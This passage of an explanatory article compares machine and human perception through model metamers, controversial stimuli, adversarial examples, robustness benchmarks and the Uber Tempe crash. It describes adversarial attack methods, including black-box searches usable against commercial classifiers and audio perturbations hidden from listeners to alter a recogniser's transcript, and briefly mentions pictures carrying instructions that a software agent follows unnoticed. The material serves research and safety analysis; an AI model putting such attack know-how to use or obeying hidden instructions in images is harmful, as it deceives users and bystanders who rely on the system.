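2. Put random noise through the model and record its activations $A'$ at the same stage.
3. Calculate the mismatch, which is the size of the difference relative to the size of the original activations:

$$\frac{\lVert A - A' \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}.$$

4. Change the noise slightly in the direction that reduces the mismatch, without changing the model, and repeat many times.
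5. Check that the match is good enough.
6. Ask people to identify the result.

In the two-pixel model, the original (3, 5) has a sum of 8. If the noise is (9, 1), its sum is 10 and the mismatch is 2/8, or 0.25. Both pixels affect the sum equally, so the procedure lowers both by the same amount and stops at (8, 0). Starting from (6, 6), it would stop at (4, 4). The procedure matches only the sum, so it doesn't push the result toward or away from looking like the original.

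Step 5 matters because, without it, people might fail to recognise an image only because the matching had failed. Feather and colleagues required the activations to match far better than those of random pairs of training examples, on three measures. The model also had to give the metamer the same label as the original. The matched activations typically had a correlation close to 1.

In step 6, the researchers asked people to name the metamer, not to judge whether it was identical to the original. People can tell two recordings of "apple" apart by the voices, but ignoring the voice may be appropriate for a network trained only to recognise words, so asking for the word is a fairer test. It is also easy to pass. A "model" that recognised nothing and only copied its input would have perfectly recognisable metamers.

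### What people saw and heard

*Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (Feather, Durango and colleagues, 2019) found that people recognised metamers from the early layers of image and speech networks but not those from the deeper layers. The 2023 study tested this on a larger scale with ten vision models, five trained on ImageNet and five on larger collections, including two versions of the caption-trained CLIP. About 20 people took part in each experiment and sorted the pictures into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

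Metamers from the early stages mostly looked like the originals, and people could name them. People did progressively worse with later stages and were close to guessing at the last ones, although the models still labelled the metamers as accurately as the natural pictures. Many of these late metamers looked like noise. People's wrong answers had no detectable pattern, so they weren't consistently mistaking dogs for bears, for example.

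The speech experiment used two networks trained to identify the word in the middle of a two-second clip. Twenty listeners chose from 793 words, so a lucky guess was very unlikely. Their accuracy also fell sharply at the late stages, where the metamers sounded like noise.

Feather and colleagues then tested whether training on labels was the cause. They tried four vision networks that had learned without labels, by producing similar activations for different crops of the same picture, but people still did little better than chance on metamers from the final stages. They also tested whether reliance on texture was the cause, but networks trained on the restyled pictures that Geirhos and colleagues had introduced did no better than ordinary ones. Small differences in how well the activations matched didn't explain the results either.

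Across the vision models, scores on a benchmark that compares models with recordings from the visual areas of primate brains had no significant relationship with how recognisable the metamers were. Three of the first five vision models ranked first, second and fourth on that benchmark. A network can therefore be among the best predictors of brain responses to natural pictures and still ignore differences that are obvious to people.

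Researchers can also use brain scans instead of people's answers to test whether a model matches human perception. Norman-Haignere and McDermott (2018), in *Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli*, played people natural sounds and artificial ones that matched them in a traditional model of hearing. The primary auditory cortex, an early stage of the brain's processing of sound, responded equally to both. Later regions, including those that respond selectively to speech or music, responded very differently.

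### One model's metamers in another model

Suppose a second two-pixel model keeps only the first pixel minus the second. It gives −2 for the original (3, 5) but 8 for (8, 0). An image can therefore match the original in one model and be very different from it in another.

Feather and colleagues found that real networks behave in much the same way. They tested each model's metamers on all the other models that take the same kind of input. The other models generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from an ordinarily trained vision network. They also tended to fail where people failed. Their average accuracy correlated with people's accuracy at 0.86 across 219 stages of the vision models and at 0.94 across 144 stages of the speech models.

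Other networks, like people, often fail to recognise a network's metamers, so many of its odd invariances seem to be its own rather than part of a shared machine way of perceiving. This suggests an easy way to screen a new model, since testing its metamers on a panel of other models can indicate which ones people probably won't recognise.

It also suggests that metamers should look more natural if they have to match several models at once. In the two-pixel case, an image that matches both models must have a sum of 8 and a difference of −2, and only the original (3, 5) has both. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that matching several real vision networks made metamers more recognisable.

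### The effect of adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that people do not notice the change or still give the same answer, but the model gives a different one. Adversarial training means training a model on such inputs with their correct labels to make it more resistant to them.

People recognised metamers more often when they came from adversarially trained vision networks than from ordinary ones, and this held for all five of the adversarially trained networks that Feather and colleagues tried first. Training with random alterations of the same size did not give the same benefit. Other models also recognised the metamers better, so adversarial training had probably removed some invariances peculiar to each network. This improvement was not obvious in advance, because unrecognisable metamers come from large changes that people notice but that don't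 affect the model's response, and training a model to tolerate tiny changes that people ignore need not make it more sensitive to large ones.

Even with this improvement, late-stage metamers were harder to recognise than natural pictures. People's scores may also overstate how recognisable the metamers were, because a rough colour or outline can be enough to pick the right answer out of 16. Adversarial training also helped most of the speech networks, especially when the researchers altered the breakdown of the sound into frequencies instead of the raw sound wave, but many late-stage metamers were still unrecognisable.

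A network's resistance to small alterations did not reliably predict how recognisable its metamers were. Among 25 adversarially trained vision models, the correlation was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, that were about equally resistant. One smoothed its internal maps before shrinking them, which prevents false patterns like those that appear on a striped shirt in a badly shrunk photograph. Its metamers were much more recognisable than the other version's, though mainly at the middle stages.

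### Inputs that divide two models

Metamers test one model at a time. To find out which of two models is more like people, an experimenter needs inputs on which the models differ, but two good models usually agree on ordinary photographs. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) compares six models that predict how different two faces will look. On random pairs of faces, the models' predictions were so similar that people's answers could hardly have separated them. On "controversial" pairs, which the researchers had optimised to make the models disagree, every layer of every model made clearly distinct predictions.

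In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) built such inputs for models that classified handwritten digits and small, simple photographs. When only one of two models had adversarial training, people's judgments tended to match that model's. When both had adversarial training, the images often didn't look like any recognizable object. Like the fooling images that Zhou and Firestone used, these images are only an indirect test of where a model separates one kind of object from another.

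The digit experiments in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) show that models and people can also respond to borderline images in quite similar ways. The researchers used classifiers to generate ambiguous digits and steer people towards a chosen answer. This worked more often with images that classifiers disagreed about than with images that left a classifier undecided. The method produced many usable images between 4 and 9 but few between 1 and 5, as a person would expect from the shapes.

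### Four adversarially trained classifiers and 60 people

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for disagreements in pictures that did contain object-like forms. They used four high-performing classifiers, two convolutional networks and two patch encoders, all with adversarial training on ImageNet. Instead of changing pixels one by one, they used BigGAN, a network that generates pictures from lists of numbers. A program tried 22 lists at a time and moved towards the more successful ones, for up to 500 rounds. For a picture $x$ that one classifier should label "lion" and the other "race car", it tried to minimise

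$$-\log f_1(\text{lion} \mid x) - \log f_2(\text{race car} \mid x),$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the probabilities that the two classifiers assign. If both assign 0.9, the total is about 0.21. Two identical classifiers could never get below about 1.39, because the best they could do is to split their probability evenly between the labels. The search needs only these probabilities and not the inner workings of the classifier, so an outsider could run it on a commercial system that reports them.

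The researchers used eight labels, including "golden retriever", "lion", "container ship" and "garbage truck", which give 56 ordered pairs. They had three pictures for each combination of a label pair with one of six pairs of classifiers, or 1,008 pictures in total. Sixty people judged 168 pictures each, without a time limit, so every picture received ten judgments. People chose between the two labels and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

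Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other adversarially trained classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. The last column of the table shows how often a person's choice matched the majority choice of the other nine people who judged the same picture, which serves as a noise ceiling.

| Classifiers and answers compared | Agreement between model and person | Prediction from other people |
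|---|---|---|
| The four, on pictures made to divide them | 48.6–51.3% | 85.0–86.8% |
| The same, only answers that people called certain | 48.0–52.6% | 92.6–93.5% |
| The 17 further classifiers, on all pictures | 60.7–73.2% | 85.9% |

We can't learn anything about the models from the average of these scores, even though scores near 50% look dramatic. On each picture, one classifier favours "lion" and the other "race car", so a person agrees with exactly one of them whichever label they choose. The two classifiers' scores must therefore average 50%, and so must the scores of all four classifiers together. The four scores of 51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6% do average exactly 50%.

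The design did not determine how the four classifiers would divide that total. To estimate how often people would side with a model that categorised pictures as they do, Reznik and colleagues used each model's own probabilities to simulate the human answers. The simulated answers matched that model's between 85.5% and 87.9% of the time. With one such model at 86%, the other three would have averaged 38%. In the real data, no classifier rose clearly above 50%, even on the pictures where all ten people gave the same answer.

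So none of the four classifiers is close to human, but the result doesn't measure how often they differ from people, because the search selects for exceptions. Four classifiers that differed from people on only one picture in a million could, in principle, all score 50% if the search found those pictures.

The 17 further classifiers better show how far the problem extends, because nothing forced their scores towards 50%. On average, a classifier agreed with a person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed 81.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so agreement between classifiers and people was a little over half as far above chance as agreement between people. The classifiers agreed with one another no better than with people, at 67.2%, which fits the finding that many of a model's odd invariances are specific to that model.

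This comparison is still somewhat biased against the machines. For every picture, at least one adversarially trained classifier had chosen a different label from any given person, and the 17 classifiers had similar training. Nobody had selected pictures for misleading people. The gap on ordinary photographs is probably smaller. The study also covers only classifiers that choose from ImageNet's labels, so it doesn't show how a current multimodal chat model would do.

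These results are compatible with the benefit of adversarial training that Feather and colleagues found. *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy* (Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, 2025) reports that such training also made networks better at predicting responses across the human auditory cortex. Reznik and colleagues explain why the benefit has limits. The training of their four classifiers covered only pictures that differed from a photograph by at most 4 steps out of 255 in each colour value. A shape between a lion and a race car differs from any photograph by much more than that, so the training does little to determine its label. Among the 17 classifiers, those that better resisted small alterations did not agree with people significantly more.

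Both teams suggest trying generative classifiers, which learn what pictures of each category look like as well as which label to give. In Golan and colleagues' experiments, such models predicted people's answers better than ordinary classifiers did. But those experiments used small, simple pictures, and Reznik and colleagues say the idea still needs testing on a collection like ImageNet.

### Whether it matters that nobody meets such inputs

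A network might label a metamer "lion" when it looks like television static to people, but this may seem unimportant because a road camera will never record such an image. Some of the evidence from Feather and colleagues supports this objection. Models with more recognisable metamers were no more accurate on unusual but recognisable pictures, such as line drawings, silhouettes and scenes altered to add snow or fog, so the metamer test doesn't predict how well a system will cope with fog.

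The look of the metamers can also exaggerate how much people and models disagree. Nearly all possible grids of pixels look like noise, and a procedure that starts from noise will tend to end near it. Even if most of the images that a network treats as a lion look like noise, nearly all of those that come from a camera may show lions. Feather and colleagues accept that networks often judge natural images and sounds much as people do.

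The objection is weaker when software searches for inputs that suit a model, because the search can produce inputs that don't occur naturally. If an engineer trains a noise filter to make a speech recogniser's activations resemble those for clean speech, the filter could succeed by producing sounds that give the right activations but are harder for people to follow. Feather and colleagues expect mismatched invariances between models and people to hinder this kind of signal enhancement. Someone who wants to deceive a system can also run such a search.

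The pictures made by Reznik and colleagues are closer to everyday life than static is, because people were often certain what the pictures showed. But these pictures also came from a search, so the 67.3% is not an estimate of how often a camera's label would match a bystander's.

### Whether people have private metamers too

Researchers can make a model's metamers because they can record all of its activity and calculate how each pixel affects it, which they can't do with a living brain. If they could, they might find images that one person takes for a lion and everyone else takes for noise. Peculiar invariances would then be normal for any system that recognises things, rather than a difference between people and machines.

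Feather and colleagues reply that adversarial training and smoother downsampling both reduced these invariances in networks, so a recogniser need not have so many of them. This doesn't show that people have few. Reznik and colleagues also concede that people may have hidden weaknesses, so they compare individuals with models that the search did not target. The 17 classifiers still agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. However, the comparison isn't quite even, because the search had targeted similar models but no people.

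Two studies have come closer to making the missing stimuli. *Deep sound synthesis matched to brain activity* (2026) describes sounds that researchers generated from patterns of activity in the human auditory cortex. The sounds were acoustically unlike natural speech and music, but they still fell into similar categories in people's brain responses and judgments. This is the opposite of the result for the networks' late-stage metamers. It is only a partial answer, because a recording of brain activity captures far less detail than a network's full activations.

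Kamao and colleagues directly measured how far a picture can change before a person notices. Eight people looked at a fixed point while an original picture and an altered one appeared briefly to the side. One of the two was then repeated, and they had to say which it was. The program made the alteration larger after a mistake and smaller after two correct answers in a row. In each condition, the thresholds for noticing a change typically varied between people by about 10% to 20% of the average, so the eight were fairly alike. But the method tests only images close to a real picture, altered in directions that a network defines, so it couldn't find a very different image, such as a patch of noise that only one person would call a lion.

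The experiment also found that alterations based on the network's first layer had to be larger before people noticed them than alterations based on its later layers. The first layer seems to register fine changes in texture that people miss. The metamers of Feather and colleagues show the opposite mismatch in late stages, which don't register changes that are obvious to people. Kamao and colleagues used only one network, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and summarised its activity in a way that discards where things are in the picture, so other networks or measures might give a different result.

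## Testing changes too small for people to notice

Late-stage metamers look very different from the original to people, but the model gives them the same label. Adversarial examples change the model's answer but not people's.

### What counts as small

Let $x$ be a picture with the correct label $c^*$, and let $p(c \mid x)$ be the probability that a network assigns to label $c$. An alteration $\delta$ turns $x$ into an adversarial example if

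$$\arg\max_{c}\, p(c \mid x+\delta) \neq c^* \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The first condition means that the network's most probable label is now wrong. In the second, $\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any number in the picture, and $\epsilon$ is the limit on that change. Researchers often set $\epsilon$ to 8/255. Picture files usually store red, green and blue as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so under this limit a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, a change of up to about 3% of the full range. An attack can change every value at once, and each picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three color values each).

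The limit is a convention, and changes of 8/255 aren't always invisible. The survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used 8/255 as its example of a "highly perturbed" picture and 1/255 for a change that is hard to spot. Researchers instead assume that changes of 8/255 don't affect what people think the picture shows.

### Robust accuracy

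Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly under every alteration within the limit. Nobody can try every alteration. Even if the 3,072 values in a picture could change only in whole steps, each would have 17 possible settings, and the number of combinations would have about 3,780 digits. Researchers instead run the strongest attacks they have and count the pictures that the network still labels correctly.

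Suppose a network labels 90 out of 100 pictures correctly and the attacks succeed on 30 of those. Its measured robust accuracy is 60%. A better attack that succeeds on five more would lower the score to 55%, and no new attack can raise it. Any measured value is therefore an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out.

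RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores networks with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard for attacks that change each pixel value by at most 8/255. A network without such training, tested by Salvatore and colleagues, classified 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly but had a robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) of 0%.

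The best result is 74% robust accuracy, which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached by training a network on 300 million synthetic pictures in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first on the leaderboard. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, based on how scores rose with larger networks and more data. They estimated that matching people with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

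They also ran a small study of how people judged the altered pictures that had fooled their network. They estimated that the original label no longer fits roughly a tenth of altered pictures, so people would score only about 90%. One altered horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse. On this estimate, the network is 16 points behind people, not 26. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), part of a dispute over how robust one system is, gives similar examples, including a house that both the network and people took for a road after changes within 8/255. Better attacks can only lower a network's score, but the score may still exaggerate how far the network is from people.

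### Hiding a change in sound

An equal limit on every value makes less sense for sound, because whether people hear a change depends on what else is playing. A loud tone can make a quieter one inaudible, an effect called masking. This happens partly because each tone shakes a stretch of the membrane in the cochlea. A loud tone at 1,000 hertz also shakes the part that responds most to 1,100 hertz, so a faint tone at 1,100 hertz adds little to the existing movement. An equally faint tone at 4,000 hertz would be easy to hear. A loud tone masks a wider range of frequencies above it than below it, and the masking continues briefly after the tone stops. Music compression formats such as MP3 store the masked parts of a recording less precisely.

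For an alteration to stay hidden, its power $P_\delta$ at each frequency $f$ and time $t$ has to stay below the threshold $\theta_x$ that the original recording creates there:

$$P_\delta(f,t) \le \theta_x(f,t).$$

A faint tone that listeners would notice in a pause may be inaudible under a loud vowel. A speech recogniser's spectrogram can still show the tone as extra energy in a frequency band next to the vowel's. In laboratory tests, researchers have used this difference to change a recogniser's transcript while listeners heard the original sentence.

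### Three explanations

Researchers don't agree on why such small changes work. One explanation is that networks respond almost linearly to small changes. Near a given picture, the score for a label then changes by about $\sum_i w_i \delta_i$, where $w_i$ is the network's sensitivity to value $i$. The largest possible change is

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|,$$

which an attacker gets by moving every value in whichever direction helps. With 3,072 values, an average sensitivity of 0.1 and $\epsilon = 8/255$, this comes to about 9.6. If the same changes had random directions, most would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.17. This explains why a network can ignore ordinary noise but fail on an alteration of the same size that somebody has calculated. Salvatore and colleagues object that attacks which recalculate the best direction after each small step work better than attacks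 that take one large step. If networks really were linear at this scale, recalculating wouldn't help.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks use real patterns in the data that people don't notice. They define a feature $f$ as any number calculated from the picture. With two categories labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful but non-robust if

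$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0.$$

A fine pattern of pixels can indicate the right category on average, but a small alteration can make it indicate the wrong one. Suppose the pattern is on average 2 steps brighter in photographs of dogs than in photographs of cats. A network can learn this difference, and an alteration of 8 steps can reverse it. The same alteration can't hide a muzzle that is 100 steps darker than the fur around it.

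To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture until an ordinary network gave it a different label, then stored it under that label. To a person, the collection looked mislabelled, with dogs filed under "cat". They trained new networks on these pictures alone and tested them on normal photographs with the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%, a network scored 63.3% when the wrong labels were random and 43.7% when each category always received the same wrong label. The same kind of network scored 95.3% after normal training. The 43.7% result is more striking than the 63.3% one because a network that had learned to call visible dogs "cat" would get every dog wrong in the test.

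The explanation also accounts for why an alteration made for one network often fools another, since both may have learned the same fine patterns. If the explanation is right, a network's reliance on these patterns is reasonable, because its training rewards only correct labels.

This explanation doesn't cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher had made adversarial examples that use no such pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the patterns are, arguing that if they are as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them.

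The remaining explanation is geometric. In a three-dimensional ball, the outer 1% of the radius contains about 3% of the volume, but in a ball with 3,072 dimensions it contains nearly all of it. In so many dimensions, almost every point can be close to some boundary, and even a small region of errors can lie near almost every correctly labelled picture. According to Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, one version of this argument applies to any classifier, including a person, that makes mistakes on ordinary noise. But it doesn't imply that people and networks fail on the same pictures.

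### Counting the dimensions of a network's "cat"

Salvatore and colleagues propose a new version of the geometric explanation. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a category as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to it with a probability above 0.9. To collect examples for a category such as "cat", they start with random noise and adjust it until the network's probability for "cat" passes 0.9. They repeat this up to a million times, with new noise each time.

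They then estimate how many dimensions the examples occupy, mainly with the participation ratio. A standard calculation finds the independent directions in which the examples vary and the variance $\lambda_j$ along each. The ratio is

$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

With three directions and variances of 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is $6^2/(16+1+1) = 2$. It would be 3 with variances of 2, 2 and 2, and 1 with variances of 6, 0 and 0. The ratio therefore counts directions but gives less weight to those with low variance. The researchers calculated the same ratio for real photographs of each category.

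| Network | Values per picture | Network's examples | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small pictures | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10–11 |
| CLIP, full-size pictures | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |

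A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring examples, gave at least 500 dimensions for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for photographs. Because volume usually grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch "exponential". The network classifies vastly more inputs as cats than people do, and most of the examples look like static.

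CLIP gives a similarity score instead of a probability for fixed labels, so the researchers could use any text as a prompt. Their control was a string of random letters. The examples for this string had as many dimensions as those for "a photo of a bedroom" and also looked like noise.

To connect dimensions with adversarial examples, they worked out a simplified case. Suppose the network's set is an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions inside a space of $D$ dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random picture to it is about

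$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R_{\text{eff}}\Big\}^2,$$

where $R_{\text{eff}}$ is a kind of average radius. The first term is the distance in directions that the ellipsoid doesn't extend in. With $D = 3{,}072$, it is about 509 for $d = 20$ but only 2 for $d = 3{,}060$. The second is any remaining distance in the directions that it does extend in. Salvatore and colleagues give a total of roughly 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions and 50 for one with all 3,072. If a network's "cat" set fills nearly every dimension, a photograph of a dog can't be far from it.

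This implies that more robust networks should have sets with fewer dimensions, and that those sets should lie further from a random picture. The researchers tested these predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness and found both trends, which also held for a smaller group of ImageNet networks. In some of the most robust networks, a few categories had ratios of about 80 to 140, and the search then sometimes produced a recognisable deer, dog or horse. They conclude that solving adversarial examples will require reducing the number of dimensions in a network's sets towards that of human concepts.

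### What the dimension count can't show

The figure of 10 to 20 dimensions describes only photographs that exist, but people also recognise drawings of cats, blue cats and cats on a badly tuned television. If someone made a million copies of one cat photograph and added different faint static to each, a person would call every copy a cat. The copies differ only in their static, which varies equally in every value, so the participation ratio of this collection is about 3,072. The set of images that people call cats therefore extends in every dimension too, and the ratio depends heavily on which members of a set somebody collects.

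The researchers collected the network's examples with a search that starts from noise, and as with metamers, such a search tends to end near its starting point. Random noise has a ratio close to 3,072, so a ratio of 3,060 may mainly describe the starting noise. The result for the nonsense prompt fits this reading. The two predictions also aren't independent, because a network that needs only small changes will show both a short distance and a high ratio. A ratio of 250 is possible only if the search has moved far from the noise.

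The thresholds are also a problem. Robust networks typically give correctly labelled photographs a probability of only 0.6 to 0.7, whereas ordinary networks often give 0.95 or more. A cut-off of 0.9 is stricter for the robust networks, which may account for some of the difference in dimensions. For CLIP, the researchers required a similarity of 0.6, but photographs usually score about 0.3 with simple descriptions, so most real photographs of a bedroom would fall outside CLIP's "bedroom" set.

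The ellipsoid also doesn't get close enough to explain an adversarial example. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only about 3, but the smallest squared distance in the simplified case is 50. The formula therefore doesn't prove the conclusion, though the conclusion may still be right for real networks, since the measured distances for the least robust ones do fall towards zero.

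The paper gives good evidence that ordinary networks confidently accept slightly altered noise as a cat, and that more robust networks need larger changes. The set of images people accept as a cat may also be far smaller than the network's, even if both sets extend in every dimension. For example, the pictures within 8/255 of one photograph span about 6% of the range in each of 3,072 dimensions, but they fill a fraction of the whole space that has more than 3,600 zeros after the decimal point. So the mismatch in volume could well be exponential, but the dimension counts don't establish that.

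The results from the 18 networks also don't show that fewer dimensions cause robustness, because adversarial training could produce both. A better test would be to shrink a network's sets by some other method and see whether its robust accuracy rises.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, gives another reason to keep these properties apart. He made large, visible changes to photographs while keeping the network's answer the same. On CIFAR-10, the network still gave the correct label with near-total confidence as the objects dissolved into coloured noise, while a second network was right only 48.5% of the time. Networks that better resisted small alterations were no better at noticing the large ones, and adversarial training didn't help. (Only five people took part in his pilot study, so the evidence that people lose the object comes mostly from other networks.)

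Salvatore and colleagues see adversarial examples as practice for the broader problem of making AI systems behave as people intend across an enormous range of inputs. The comparison is reasonable because both problems involve far more situations than anyone can test. But their experiments cover only image classifiers and CLIP, and don't show whether success at one problem would help with the other.

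### People are slightly swayed too

Human and machine vision would differ sharply if these alterations had no effect on people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether they do with 38 people. They altered pictures to fool ten networks at once, with an added stage that imitated how human vision blurs away from the centre of gaze. Each picture appeared for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and people chose between two answers such as "cat" and "dog". Pixel values could change by up to 32 steps out of 255, which is easy to see.

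Any visible pattern might make a picture harder to recognise, so a control condition used the same alteration turned upside down. People made more mistakes when the alteration was the right way up. Veerabadran and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers, describe what appears to be the same experiment and put the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". More often than chance would predict, they chose the label that the alteration favoured. With unlimited time, people generally recognised the altered pictures correctly, although a later test with cats and dogs still found an error rate of 13.5%, compared with 8.9% for the control.

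Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, from 2 to 16 steps. Almost 400 people in each experiment saw two versions of one picture side by side. The picture might be an omelette, with one version altered towards "cat", and people were asked which version looked more like a cat. Averaged over all sizes of change, they chose the same version as the networks about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. With changes of just 2 steps, they did so 52% of the time. A network that wasn't used to make the alterations did so 85.3% of the time.

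So in 100 such choices, the alteration shifts the balance by about two choices for people and 35 for the network. The effect on people is real, because it appeared in several experiments with different controls, but the question was designed to reveal a very slight preference. When people had to name a single altered picture, they made few errors, even at 16 steps.

Image alterations influence people much more when they are made using adversarially trained networks. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports that such alterations changed about 90% of people's answers, while alterations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect. When the researchers targeted one of nine animal categories, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance. Showing the pictures for longer, up to 0.8 seconds,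 made little difference. Influencing people still took alterations about twice as strong as influencing similar networks.

Gaziv and colleagues call these alterations small, but they measured size differently, limiting the square root of the summed squared changes to 30. Spread evenly over a picture with 150,528 values, this is about 20 steps out of 255 per value, or roughly two and a half times the usual limit of 8. Some of the altered pictures may also no longer show the original animal. If somebody paints a convincing dog's face over a cat, a person who says "dog" hasn't made a mistake, and the same may be true of some alterations that look like fine texture. The results therefore show that alterations made using adversarially trained networks affect what people see, but not that people are as easy to fool as an ordinary network.

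### Attacks outside the laboratory

Setting every pixel value in an image requires control of the file. A person who uploads a photograph to a website has that control, but a person standing in front of a road camera doesn't. The camera's angle, the light and sensor noise all alter the image before the network receives it.

Attacks are still possible despite these obstacles. Elsayed and colleagues cite earlier work in which altered pictures still fooled networks after being photographed, and in which a printed patch made a network output "toaster" from several viewpoints. An attacker may not need access to the network. In Elsayed and colleagues' own tests, alterations made for ten networks fooled two others 57% to 89% of the time, though with changes of 32 or 40 steps.

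However, alterations that still fool a machine when the viewpoint changes tend to be easier for people to see. The toaster patch looks somewhat like a toaster to people, and a picture of a cat altered so that a machine would classify it as a computer from different angles acquired computer-like details. This visibility helps the people nearby only if they know that an odd sticker can affect a machine. A related risk is that a picture may contain instructions that a software agent follows and its user doesn't notice.

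There seems to be no well-documented case of someone causing an injury by imperceptibly changing what a camera or microphone picked up. This is some evidence that the practical risk has been low so far, perhaps because attackers usually have easier options, such as covering a sign or shining a light into the lens. But it is weaker evidence than it would be for visible sabotage, because if nobody noticed the change, investigators would probably record an ordinary recognition error unless they had kept the original image or sound and tested it.

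## Tracing accidents and errors back to a difference in perception

Researchers designed the experiments described so far to reveal differences in perception, and a wrong answer in them harmed nobody. In a real accident, a machine's misperception is only one of several possible causes. An investigator can put three questions to any incident:

1. Would an attentive person in the same place have perceived the thing correctly?
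2. Did the misperception cause the harm, or did the planning software, the interface or the supervision cause it?
3. Did people nearby act on a wrong belief about what the machine had seen or heard?

If fog hid the road from people and machines alike, the error doesn't reflect a difference between them, although it may still be dangerous. An investigator can test whether a misperception caused the harm by asking whether the harm would still have happened if the machine had perceived correctly and everything else had stayed the same. More than one cause can pass this test, as both the false alert and the missed cancellation do at Kenwood High School. The principal there also acted on the wrong belief that the alert still stood.

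### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an experimental self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was testing the car, a modified Volvo, with one human operator behind the wheel. The driving software combined data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the car's records. The sequence below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

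| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
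| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its label and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary, and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. It tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds but never correctly predicted her path or labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB found that Uber's design made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

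A person might also have been unsure whether the shape ahead was a cyclist or someone on foot, but would still have seen it moving across the road, because people can tell where a thing is heading without settling what it is. Uber's software discarded an object's history when the object's label changed. The company later changed the software to keep that history.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid hitting Herzberg or make the crash less severe. Its investigators visited the site at the same time of night and found that visibility was considerably better than in the car's video, where she appears only about two seconds before the impact.

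A rough calculation suggests that a correct prediction would also have prevented the crash. A car travelling at speed $v$ with constant braking $a$ needs a distance of

$$\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared. When the software recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and needed about 27 metres to stop. It was only about 21 metres away. At 2.6 seconds before impact, it was about 48 metres away and needed about 28 metres, or 42 if the braking built up no faster than Uber's settings allowed.

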